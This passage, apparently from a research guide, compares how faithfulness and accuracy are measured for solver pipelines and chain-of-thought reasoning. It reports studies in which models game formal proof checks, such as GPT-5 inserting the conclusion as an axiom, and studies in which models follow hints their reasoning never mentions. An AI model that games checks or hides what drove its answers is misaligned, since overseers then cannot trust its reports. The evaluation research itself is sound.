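In the worked example, these figures are 70%, 95%, 85% and 60%. Readers can use them to calculate the gap under any treatment of failures, including a fallback. Results from a direct-answer arm show whether written reasoning helped at all with that type of question.

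A pilot on the tuning questions can show which types are too easy or too hard. If free-form reasoning scores above about 95% on a type, harder questions of that type will be more informative. Finding them is simple with ZebraLogic because its puzzles come in graded sizes, and testing each size shows where the two methods differ in accuracy.

An overall average is useful only with stated weights. A company choosing a system should weight each problem type by how often its users ask such questions. A research paper has no natural set of weights, so it should report whether the gap changes sign when test sets, rather than questions, are weighted equally. Its claims should cover only the problem types tested. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026), for example, limits its conclusions to problems whose constraints can be written explicitly and where a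 solver's search can replace repeated generation by the model.

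## Measuring faithfulness the same way on both sides

People usually accept a less accurate pipeline because they expect its steps to explain its answers. Whether the steps do explain the answers needs measuring as much as the accuracy gap does, but papers on solver pipelines often infer it from the pipeline's design instead.

### What the design guarantees

A solver pipeline's faithfulness guarantee covers only execution, the solver's step from program to answer, and not the translation stage, which Lyu and colleagues call opaque. *Language Models with Rationality* (2023) applies the same limit to a system in which a solver picks a consistent set of beliefs from those a language model states. The paper calls the explanation faithful to the whole system's prediction but makes no claim about the reasoning inside the model.

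Even after translation, the guarantee is incomplete. Lyu and colleagues' programs contain plain-language comments, which the interpreter ignores. A comment could read "add the cars that arrive" above a line that subtracts them, and a reader who doesn't know Python would trust the comment. Pan and colleagues allow a language model to put the solver's output back into words. On AR-LSAT, most of their system's answers came from the chain-of-thought fallback, which has no guarantee.

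In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit the translation stage. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to solve 303 logic problems by writing axioms (statements taken as given) and a proof in Lean, whose checker accepts only valid proofs. The checker doesn't test whether the axioms match the English premises, so a model could list the conclusion as an axiom and prove it in one line. The researchers found no systematic cheating when the models wrote axioms and proof together. When told to prove an answer that the premises didn't support, the models mostly reported failure.

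The results changed when one call wrote the axioms and another had to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, and in more than half of these the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two calls exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1's errors were harder to catch because they were already in the translation. In one problem, a premise gave the place where someone had won, while the conclusion was about the event. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included the remark that reading the premise as being about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but its translation used that reading anyway, and the resulting proof was valid.

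### Testing only one side

Suppose a paper reports that its pipeline is 100% faithful by construction, and that chain-of-thought scored 60% on a test with misleading hints in the prompt. The difference between these numbers doesn't measure anything, because the 100% follows from a definition and concerns execution, while the 60% measures how often the chain mentioned what had influenced it.

The pipeline can be tested with a hint as well. If the car park prompt adds "I think the answer is 7", the model might write 4 for the number of cars that arrive, and the interpreter would then compute 3 + 4 = 7. The answer follows from the program, but the program doesn't show where the 4 came from, and a chain that hid the hint in this way would have lost points. Without running this test, we can't know whether the pipeline would score above or below 60%.

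*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning sufficient if it determines the answer, necessary if changing it changes the answer, and complete if it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. A solver makes the program sufficient. It also makes the program necessary, in the sense that any change to the program that affects its output changes the answer. A solver can't make the program complete, and the hinted program is incomplete because it leaves out the hint.

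### Truncating the reasoning and inserting mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced two tests that researchers still use. They sampled 100 chains per question from a model with 175 billion parameters. In the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for an answer at each cut. If the answer matches the final one when most of the chain is missing, the model may have reached that answer before writing the rest.

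In the mistake test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the original model's reasoning to contain an error, and the original model continues from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a TV, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to find what share of the population owns at least four TVs. It originally answered 7.2%. After the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and picked 4.67%, so its answer did depend on the altered sentence.

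The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the positions of the cut or mistake. Higher scores suggest that the model relied more on its chain.

| Task | Truncation | Mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
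| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The lowest scores could occur even if the chains described the model's thinking accurately, because a model that is right 96% of the time without reasoning will rarely change its answer when part of the chain is removed. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the model has reached its conclusion can still be faithful, and that a good score rules out only one kind of failure.

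The mistake test also penalises a model that corrects the error. Both tests can miss a step that the model used. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) points out that a model may have several valid routes to an answer, so it can lose one and still reach the answer.

Truncation doesn't work for programs. Half a program usually won't run, so a solver pipeline would get a nearly perfect score just because it crashed. Asking the model to answer from the unfinished program avoids the crash, but then the model produces the answer instead of the solver.

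The mistake test works if the model rewrites everything after the mistake. An experimenter can change the first line of the car park program from 3 cars to 4 and have the model write the remaining lines. If the model adds the 2 arrivals, the later steps followed from the altered one, and the program returns 6. If it writes "total = 5", it has ignored the change, and the program returns 5. Editing a finished program and rerunning it tests only the Python interpreter. For isolated subquestions, the experimenter replaces one subanswer, then reruns the final call and any subquestions that depend on the replacement.

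### Adding a biasing hint

For this test, researchers ask each question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. They keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) analysed 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with five kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to those answers in 10,276 of 29,880 runs.

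Measuring faithfulness also requires a way to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 chains. The first used 38 text patterns, the second backed those patterns with a panel of three language models, and the third used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

| Chains rated faithful | Text patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
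|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the panel classifies the chains and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 does, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The classifiers disagree most about flattery of authority. A typical chain includes a mention that the professor suggested B, followed by chemistry that "also" leads to B. The panel counted such a mention as disclosure, but Claude Sonnet 4 often didn't, because the reason given for the answer is the chemistry. Of the 2,034 chains with this kind of hint, 883 passed with the panel and failed with Claude Sonnet 4, and only 2 did the reverse.

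Both readings are defensible, as Young argues, but a study that compares formats has to apply the same one throughout. Patterns written for prose, such as "the professor suggested", will miss a variable called professor_answer. A program without comments gives the model nowhere to mention the professor, so both prompts should invite notes on anything that influenced the answer. People should then check a sample of the classifier's labels in each format.

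A model can also switch to the hinted answer by chance. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) collected chains from questions that a model got wrong at first but right when given a hint, which it never mentioned. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B those questions again without the hint, it got 59% of them right. Hints towards one specific wrong answer should produce fewer chance switches, and a second run without the hint shows how many to expect.

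The disclosure rate alone can mislead, because a constraint may change how often a hint has any effect. Suppose a hint changes 40 of 100 free-form answers, and the chains mention it in 30 of those cases. It changes 5 of the pipeline's answers, and the program's comments mention it in one. Free-form reasoning then has the higher disclosure rate (75% against 20%), but also more answers that changed without disclosure (10 against 4). This problem matters most for isolated subquestions, since many of them will never contain the hint.

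### Editing a rubric and checking the score

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a simple rule determines the answer from the intermediate structure. In chemistry grading, the model marks six to eight rubric items true or false and then gives the student a score, which should be the weighted sum of the true items. The researchers edited the marked rubric, returned it to the model with the student's answer, and checked whether the new score matched the new sum. They also edited queries over tables, traces of a program's variables, and the subanswers in a fact-checking task.

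If C(M) is the answer that structure M implies and M* is the edited structure, their strictest measure is

strong faithfulness = share of cases where the answer is C(M) before the edit and C(M*) after it.

These are averages over 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters:

| Task | Structure edited | Answer matches before edit | Answer matches after edit | Both match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
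| Chemistry grading | Rubric | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | Subanswers | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Claims about tables | Query | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting code output | Trace of variables | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the drop from the "before" column to the "both" column, and conclude that models treat the structure as influential context but don't reliably base their answers on it. But that drop can never be negative, and arithmetic errors alone can cause it. A model that always uses the rubric but adds it up correctly only 80% of the time would match both the original and the edited rubric about 64% of the time, a drop of 16 points. Qwen3 32B matched its own rubric 85% of the time and the edited one 86% of the time, but matched both only 75% of the time.

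Comparing the "before" and "after" columns is more informative. Models followed edited rubrics nearly as often as their own, but they followed edited subanswers and code traces much less often. The largest model, Qwen3 235B, followed its own code traces 74% of the time and edited ones 17% of the time.

Even that fall is ambiguous, because the model can still see the function and the edited trace contains an error. A model that recalculates and gives the right output therefore fails the test. A teacher who corrects a rubric item wants the score to change, but few people want a model to repeat a planted bug. In the standard prompt, the researchers didn't tell the model that someone might have edited the structure. When they told Qwen3 8B to treat the structure as the ultimate truth, strong faithfulness rose from 52% to 63% on rubrics but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

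Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error into a correct structure than one that corrected their own mistake. However, the two kinds of edit were made on different questions, and the corrections were on questions that were already hard for the model.

The drop mostly disappeared, falling below 3 points in most cases, when the model only had to pass the structure to a tool that calculated the answer. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, still had a drop of 26 points on rubrics. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original drop to difficulty with the calculation. But the tool also prevents the model from giving an answer that contradicts the structure, so this experiment can't separate the two causes. It does confirm that using software for the calculation ensures that the answer follows from the steps, which a solver pipeline already guarantees.

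### Faithfulness scores that follow accuracy

Lanham and colleagues also used a quicker measure of unfaithfulness: the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without chain-of-thought. Accuracy limits this score directly. If a model is right on a share a₀ of the questions without reasoning and a₁ with it,

share of same answers ≥ a₀ + a₁ − 1,

because both answers must be right on at least that many questions. On ARC Easy, where both accuracies are 96%, at least 92% of the answers have to match, whatever the model did internally.

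The bound can make a solver pipeline look more faithful than chain-of-thought simply because the pipeline's extra mistakes allow it to agree less often with the direct answers. Suppose direct answers are 80% accurate, chain-of-thought 90% and the pipeline 70%. Chain-of-thought must then agree with the direct answers on at least 70% of questions, while the minimum for the pipeline is 50%.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, applied the measure to three families of open models. Weak models also repeated their answers, often because they favoured one letter whatever the question. To correct for this, the researchers divided the score by N, the share of questions on which the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. They compared both scores with accuracy using R², the share of the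 variation that a straight line accounts for. R² was 0.025 for the original score and 0.74 for the normalised one. This result led them to doubt that the metric measures faithfulness.

Some of that 0.74 may come from the normalisation. A model that always picks A gives the same answer every time, so its N and its normalised score are both 1. A model that always picks the correct option out of four also gives the same answer every time, but that option keeps its letter after only about a quarter of shuffles, so N is about 0.25 and the normalised score is about 4. Dividing by N raises the scores of accurate models. The original score also depends on accuracy, through the bound above, and most strongly for accurate models.

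Angdembay and colleagues found a similar problem at the level of single chains. They tested how well various signals pick out unfaithful chains in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), where people labelled chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They measured this with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a signal gives a randomly chosen unfaithful chain a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5, a perfect detector scores 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the signal tends to rate faithful chains as more suspicious.

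For a signal that only flags a chain or doesn't,

AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of unfaithful chains flagged − share of faithful chains flagged).

Flagging every chain that ends in a wrong answer catches 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains (69%) and wrongly flags 281 of the 963 faithful ones (29%), so its AUROC is about 0.70. The table covers the 633 chains for which the researchers had every metric.

| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
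|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Answer barely changes when a step is removed | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Answer barely changes as steps are added | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Steps lack support from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Flagging chains with wrong answers, which requires an answer key, detected unfaithful chains at least as well as every purpose-built metric. The step-removal metric tended to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful, and reached only 0.651 when its scores were reversed. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can rebuild a missing step, whereas a chain written to justify a given answer no longer works without it. On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance, though the intervals don't rule out a modest effect. The language-model judge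 was the only method that still worked there, though less well than on right answers.

The human labels are weak evidence. The annotators could probably see whether each answer was right, and the benchmark's instructions for model judges treat abrupt jumps in logic as a sign of unfaithfulness, which would link the labels to errors. The 69% also depends on the version of the data, since the counts in the benchmark's paper give 52%. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness also applies.

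Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided human labels by altering which facts models treat as true. For example, they might make one copy of a model treat Berlin as the capital of France and another treat London as the capital. Both copies would answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful only to the first. A good metric should therefore score that explanation higher for the first copy than for the second. All seven metrics they tested, including truncation and inserted mistakes, often failed to beat random guessing, although graded scores did better than yes-or-no verdicts. *CASE* (2026) cites the same study as showing that truncation is among the most reliable metrics, which can be true even if all seven are poor.

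### Which tests work on every format

| Test | Program run by a solver | Isolated subquestions | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncate the steps | Usually crashes | Works if the final call accepts a partial list | Works |
| Insert a mistake and rewrite the rest | Works | Works | Works |
| Add a hint | Works if the program can carry notes | Works | Works |
| Edit finished steps and check the answer | Passes by design | Works if the subanswers imply one answer | Works only if the text implies one answer |
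| Compare with an answer given without steps | Works, but follows accuracy | Works, but follows accuracy | Works, but follows accuracy |

Some faithfulness measures work for only one format. *FLARE* (2024) has a model simulate how a logic program would search for an answer, then compares the simulation with the software's actual search. This measure can't be used on free text because there is no such search to compare with.

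That leaves inserted mistakes and hints as the two tests to run on every arm. The mistake should change the same fact in each format, such as 3 cars to 4. If a model invents the errors instead, it may produce more damaging ones in code than in prose. A control run that rewords the step without changing its meaning shows how often answers change by chance. Hidden reasoning has to be on for every arm or off for every arm, because a model that can re-solve the problem there can ignore an altered step in any format.

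Faithfulness scores vary with accuracy, so the comparison should use the same questions on both sides and report separate results for questions both sides answered correctly and questions both got wrong. The tests should also run on the pipeline users would get, including any fallback or vote.

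## Reporting accuracy and faithfulness together

Running the same tests on every system gives each one an accuracy score and several faithfulness scores. Often one system is more accurate and another more faithful, so which looks better can depend on how researchers combine the scores. Radhakrishnan and colleagues faced this problem in 2023, and their study is a useful example because they published nearly all the numbers behind their main chart.

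### Three ways to reason with one model

The researchers compared chain-of-thought, factored decomposition, and a method in between called chain-of-thought decomposition. In this third method, the model writes the same kind of subquestions and subanswers as in factored decomposition, but in a single reply and with the original question in its context. Comparing it with ordinary chain-of-thought shows the effect of the subquestion format, while comparing it with factored decomposition mainly shows the effect of isolating the subquestions.

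The model answered 300 questions from each of four test sets. For every method, a second model picked the best of five samples.

| Accuracy | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (yes-or-no questions only) | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| StrategyQA | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
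| Average | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

The subquestion format lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and answering the subquestions in isolation lowered it by another 3.8. The model scored 79.7% when it was given worked examples but answered without reasoning. Factored decomposition therefore kept about a third of the 6.3 points that chain-of-thought added to that score.

The true accuracy gap may be somewhat larger, because all three prompts used the same 14 example questions, which the researchers originally chose for factored decomposition. They added questions to fix faults they saw in the model's reasoning, such as subquestions that made no sense on their own. However, training a model to decompose questions might shrink the gap, a possibility the researchers leave open.

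They measured faithfulness with truncated reasoning, inserted mistakes and two kinds of misleading cue. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer. In the other, the correct option in every worked example was A. A higher number means more faithful reasoning in every row:

| Test | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
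| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy, user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Change in accuracy, every example has answer A | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Average of the two bias tests | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Factored decomposition did best on every test. The model responded to mistakes far more often with chain-of-thought decomposition than with chain-of-thought, but a user's wrong suggestion also swayed it more. That suggestion lowered accuracy by only 16.6 points when the model saw examples and answered without reasoning, so reasoning in a single context seems to have made the model easier to sway.

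The researchers also ran a test that favoured factored decomposition, but they didn't count it as evidence of faithfulness. Users described their own views before asking a question, and the model avoided siding with them in 14.7% of its answers with factored decomposition, compared with 4.7% with chain-of-thought. But the model discussed the users' views in its reasoning, so their influence wasn't hidden. Factored decomposition probably scored better because its subquestions didn't bring out what the user believed. Including this test would have made the researchers' method look better for a reason unrelated to faithfulness.

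### The frontier and the score behind it

Radhakrishnan and colleagues plotted accuracy against a single faithfulness score and drew a Pareto frontier. A method is on the frontier if no other method does at least as well on both measures and better on at least one. Chain-of-thought, chain-of-thought decomposition and factored decomposition were all on it, since accuracy fell somewhat and the faithfulness score rose from each method to the next.

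A frontier doesn't require anyone to decide how much accuracy a given amount of faithfulness is worth. The single faithfulness score does contain such a decision, though, because it combines three metrics: truncation, inserted mistakes and the average of the bias tests. The researchers scaled each metric to a range of 0 to 1 and took the mean. They don't give the formula, but a common choice is

scaled score = (method's score − worst score) / (best score − worst score).

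Applied to their three methods, it gives:

| Scaled score | Chain-of-thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Bias | 0.38 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Factored decomposition ranks first under any weights because it is best on every metric. The order of the other two methods depends on the weights. Chain-of-thought decomposition leads chain-of-thought only because of the mistake test, and would trail it by 0.05 to 0.19 without that test. With all three metrics, chain-of-thought moves ahead once bias gets more than 54% of the total weight and the other two metrics split the rest equally. Someone who mainly worries about hidden influences on an answer could reasonably choose such a weight.

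The researchers use a simple average because they make no claim about which tests matter most. But equal weighting is still a choice, and here it gives two-thirds of the score to tests that alter the reasoning and one-third to tests that bias the prompt. On the bias metric alone, chain-of-thought dominates chain-of-thought decomposition, which then drops off the frontier. That result is also fragile, because the two methods differ in accuracy by about five of the 1,200 questions.

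Scaling from worst to best also makes the differences look larger. Dividing each score by 100 instead, and counting bias as 1 minus the loss of accuracy, gives averages of 0.36, 0.41 and 0.50. Factored decomposition's score of 1.00 doesn't mean it is fully faithful. Inserted mistakes changed only about a third of its answers, even though the researchers judged that over two-thirds of the altered samples contained errors that should have changed the answer.

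Another problem is that each score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose the comparison had included a solver pipeline that changed its answer after 80% of inserted mistakes and scored between the existing methods on the other two metrics. The scaled mistake score for chain-of-thought decomposition would fall from 0.80 to 0.27, and its average from 0.30 to 0.12. Chain-of-thought's average would stay at 0.13, so it would rank above chain-of-thought decomposition even though neither method had changed.

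A method can be on the frontier and still perform about as well as a random mix of two other methods. When accuracy and truncation are the only measures, chain-of-thought decomposition is on the frontier, with 85.6% accuracy and a truncation score of 11.7. A team could get nearly the same averages by sending a random tenth of the questions to factored decomposition and the rest to chain-of-thought prompting.

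Drawing a separate frontier for each metric avoids having to weight the metrics. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, did this for methods that shorten chain-of-thought. They measured safety, hallucination and multilingual accuracy, not faithfulness, but faced the same reporting problem. On Qwen3-8B, a training method called L1 was on the frontiers for multilingual accuracy and for recognising unanswerable questions, but not on either safety frontier. When they resampled their data 10,000 times, the same set of methods made up one of the safety frontiers in only 30.8% of the resamples, so a frontier drawn as a single line can look much more certain than it is.

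### Right and faithful on the same question

Separate averages don't show how often a system is right and faithful at once. These two invented systems are both 80% accurate, and both reason faithfully on 70% of questions:

| Of 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right and faithful | 70 | 50 |
| Right but unfaithful | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong but faithful | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong and unfaithful | 20 | 0 |

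If a is the accuracy and f is the faithful share, the averages give only a range:

a + f − 1 ≤ share both right and faithful ≤ the smaller of a and f.

This range can be too wide to rank real systems. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Qwen2.5 7B was 88.6% accurate and 74.0% faithful on AQuA, the algebra test set, while Llama 3.1 8B was 75.3% accurate and 78.0% faithful. These figures imply that Qwen was both right and faithful on 62.6% to 74.0% of the problems and Llama on 53.3% to 75.3%, so either model could be ahead.

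The benchmark's four-way table of all 1,183 chains removes this uncertainty for the whole set:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 (51.1%) | 185 (15.6%) |
| Wrong answer | 189 (16.0%) | 204 (17.2%) |

About 67% of answers were right, and about 67% of chains were faithful. If the two were independent, 530 chains would be both right and faithful, but the annotators found 605. The reasoning was faithful for 77% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. The paper puts the share of chains that were wrong, unfaithful or both at nearly 40%, but its own counts give 49%.

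The table also separates wrong chains that call for different responses. The stated steps should help a reader find the error in the 189 chains that were wrong but faithful, 73 of which came from LogiQA, the logic test set. Correcting the stated steps might not fix the answer in the 204 chains that were wrong and unfaithful, 79 of which came from TruthfulQA. However, the annotators may have judged chains with wrong answers more harshly.

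Filling in such a four-way table requires a faithfulness verdict on every question. The averages that Radhakrishnan and colleagues published can't be used for this, because an average drop in accuracy under a biasing hint doesn't show whether the reasoning on a particular question was faithful.

The test in *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) does give a verdict for each question. It inserts a flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and compares the result with an ordinary run. The model passes if its reasoning and answer are consistent in both runs and the inserted argument changes the reasoning, the answer or both. Twelve open models passed in 50.3% of cases. However, a model fails if it openly points out the flaw and returns to its original answer. A team that wants models to correct errors openly would need to count such cases separately before using the verdicts in a four-way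 table.

### Holding one measure fixed

Another way to report a trade-off is to set a required level of faithfulness and find the most accurate method that reaches it. With the scores from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the cost depends on which requirement a user sets:

| Requirement | Most accurate method that meets it | Accuracy given up |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by at most 25 points | Chain-of-thought | 0 |
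| Inserted mistakes change at least 25% of answers | Chain-of-thought decomposition | 0.4 points |
| Truncation score of at least 15 | Factored decomposition | 4.2 points |
| A wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by at most 15 points | Factored decomposition | 4.2 points |

This is easier to act on than a composite score, but it treats methods just above and just below the required level very differently. The team therefore needs to set that level before it sees the results.

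Comparing faithfulness at equal accuracy shows whether the constrained pipeline is more faithful or only seems so because it makes more mistakes. How much this matters depends on the faithfulness metric. Bentham and colleagues found a strong link between accuracy and their normalised metric. Han and colleagues, using a different metric, found a correlation of only 0.09 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.31) after allowing for differences between models and tasks.

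Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, also found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithfulness and wrong answers on maths and multi-step questions. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that a related property, how informative a model's reasoning is to an overseer, correlated positively with maths ability for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 but negatively for Qwen3 4B. Since these links vary so much, researchers need to check them for their own metric and models.

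Using a different model to equalise accuracy is risky, because models differ in faithfulness for reasons other than accuracy. Lanham and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people could choose a model of a size that gives faithful reasoning on their task. In the model family they tested, that size was often around 13 billion parameters. Bentham and colleagues repeated the test on other families and found that the turning point in faithfulness was about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and below 7 billion for Llama 2.

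Training can affect faithfulness more than model size does. In Han and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B passed 73.3% of the time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B passed 27.5% of the time. They also tested two 7-billion-parameter models that had already been trained on worked examples. Adding reinforcement learning that mostly rewarded correct final answers lowered one model's pass rate from 60.1% to 46.3% and the other's from 61.4% to 50.9%. Changing the model could therefore affect faithfulness more than the constraint under study does.

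It is safer to keep the model fixed and vary something else, such as the token budget. Suppose a team measures how often inserted mistakes change the answer at three budgets:

| Budget | Free-form accuracy | Free-form answers changed | Pipeline accuracy | Pipeline answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 78% | 30% | 74% | 40% |
| Medium | 82% | 26% | 78% | 42% |
| Large | 86% | 20% | 82% | 41% |

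In this invented case, the pipeline leads by 21 points on faithfulness at the large budget but is 4 points less accurate. When both methods are at 82% accuracy, it still leads by 15 points, so most of its advantage remains after matching. The matched comparison pairs a medium budget with a large one, so the team also has to report compute.

### Compute as a third measure

The system that looks best on accuracy and faithfulness may cost far more to run. In the invented comparison below, the larger model has 100 billion parameters and the smaller one 10 billion. Compute follows a common approximation, in which the number of arithmetic operations is twice the number of active parameters times the number of tokens:

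| System | Tokens | Accuracy | Answers changed by a mistake | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, short chain | 1,000 | 84% | 20% | 200 trillion |
| Smaller model, long chain | 15,000 | 82% | 35% | 300 trillion |
| Smaller model, solver pipeline | 2,500 | 80% | 35% | 50 trillion |

The long chain dominates the solver pipeline on accuracy and faithfulness. But the pipeline uses a sixth of the compute, so it is on the Pareto frontier when compute is included as a third measure. It is the only option if compute is limited to 100 trillion operations per question.

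The first two rows represent the trade OpenAI described, using a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger model. Reporting that trade fairly requires all three measures.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) give one reason why a smaller model's chain might be more informative. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through its reasoning. On MMLU questions, the probe for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 was accurate almost from the start, while the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. The large model's answer often seemed to be fixed long before its text revealed it.

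The researchers didn't match the models on accuracy or compute, and the questions were much easier for the large model. On harder science questions, the probe for the same large model improved gradually along with the written reasoning. The difference between models may therefore reflect how easy the questions were for each one. A fairer comparison would give each model questions that are about equally hard for it when it answers without reasoning.

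Their results also show that more tokens don't always add useful reasoning. Stopping when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on the harder questions, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish efficient reasoning from short reasoning. They map which earlier steps each step logically needs, then measure how strongly the model's prediction of each step depends on the steps before it. If a chain about the car park also includes a calculation of the number of wheels but never uses the result, any dependence within that calculation counts as inefficient. The calculation could still be faithful if its steps depend on the ones they appear to depend on.

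*Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) reports accuracy, faithfulness and compute together for PrOntoQA, a set of generated logic problems. Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters translated the problems for the solver Z3. This method was nearly always right, and it was more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 reasoning in text while using about 20% of the compute. Z3 took 1 to 10 milliseconds to solve each problem.

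Their faithfulness score, though, measures only whether a reply contained the required facts and rules in the order that the prompted strategy prescribed, so a model could reach its answer another way and still pass. They report that score for the large models reasoning in text, and accuracy and compute for the solver pipelines. The study therefore shows that the pipelines use much less compute on problems that suit a solver, but it doesn't compare the two approaches on faithfulness.

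### One score or several

The strongest reason to report the measures separately is that people use the same system in different ways. Someone who only needs answers can use either System A or System B, since both are 80% accurate. A teacher who wants worked solutions would choose System A, which is both right and faithful on 70 questions, compared with 50 for System B. An auditor who reads every explanation might choose System B, because all 20 of its wrong answers come with faithful reasoning that could expose the error, while none of System A's do. Even the share of questions that are both right and faithful would mislead the auditor, because it is higher for System A.

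The properties can also vary independently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A clear chain with a missing step might get the same average score as a complete chain that nobody can follow, but a developer would need to fix a different problem in each.

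Composite scores that include compute can hide a serious loss. Zeng and colleagues compare each shortened model with its original using

score = (new result / original result)² × (original length / new length)^0.5,

where a score above 1 means a net benefit. A pruned version of QwQ-32B refused 54.2% of harmful requests, down from 64.2%, yet it scored 1.02 because its chains were only about half as long. Zeng and colleagues report a separate score for each kind of test and argue against merging them, but even this safety score turns a 10-point loss into a small gain. The exponents express a view about how much safety a shorter chain is worth, and many users wouldn't share it.

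The reply is that people have to choose a system in the end, and a long list of scores doesn't tell them how. It also lets researchers put the test their own method wins in the headline. Frontiers become less useful as the list grows. If two methods are equally good and each of m independent measures is equally likely to favour either one, the chance that one dominates the other is

2 × (1/2)^m,

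or 50% with two measures, 12.5% with four and under 1% with eight. With enough measures, almost every method is on the frontier.

This is a good argument for stating a decision rule, but not for publishing only its result. A team can set its weights or minimum requirements before the test, then report the outcome and how much the weights could change without altering the ranking. For oversight, minimum requirements usually make more sense than an average, because a high score on inserted mistakes doesn't make up for a model that a user's wrong suggestion can influence without appearing in its reasoning.

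A record for each question is the most useful thing to publish. It should show whether each system was right, the result of every faithfulness test, and the tokens and solver time each system used. For a bias test, the record should include the answers with and without the hint, and whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Readers can then build the four-way table, apply their own requirements and recalculate any composite score with different weights.

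## How large a gap the data can detect

A record for each question also lets readers work out whether a gap could be due to chance. Two equally accurate systems rarely get the same score, because any set of questions will happen to suit one of them slightly better.

### The error in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set that researchers could have asked. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error that this draw causes. For a system with accuracy p on n questions,

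SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If two systems answer separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap between them is

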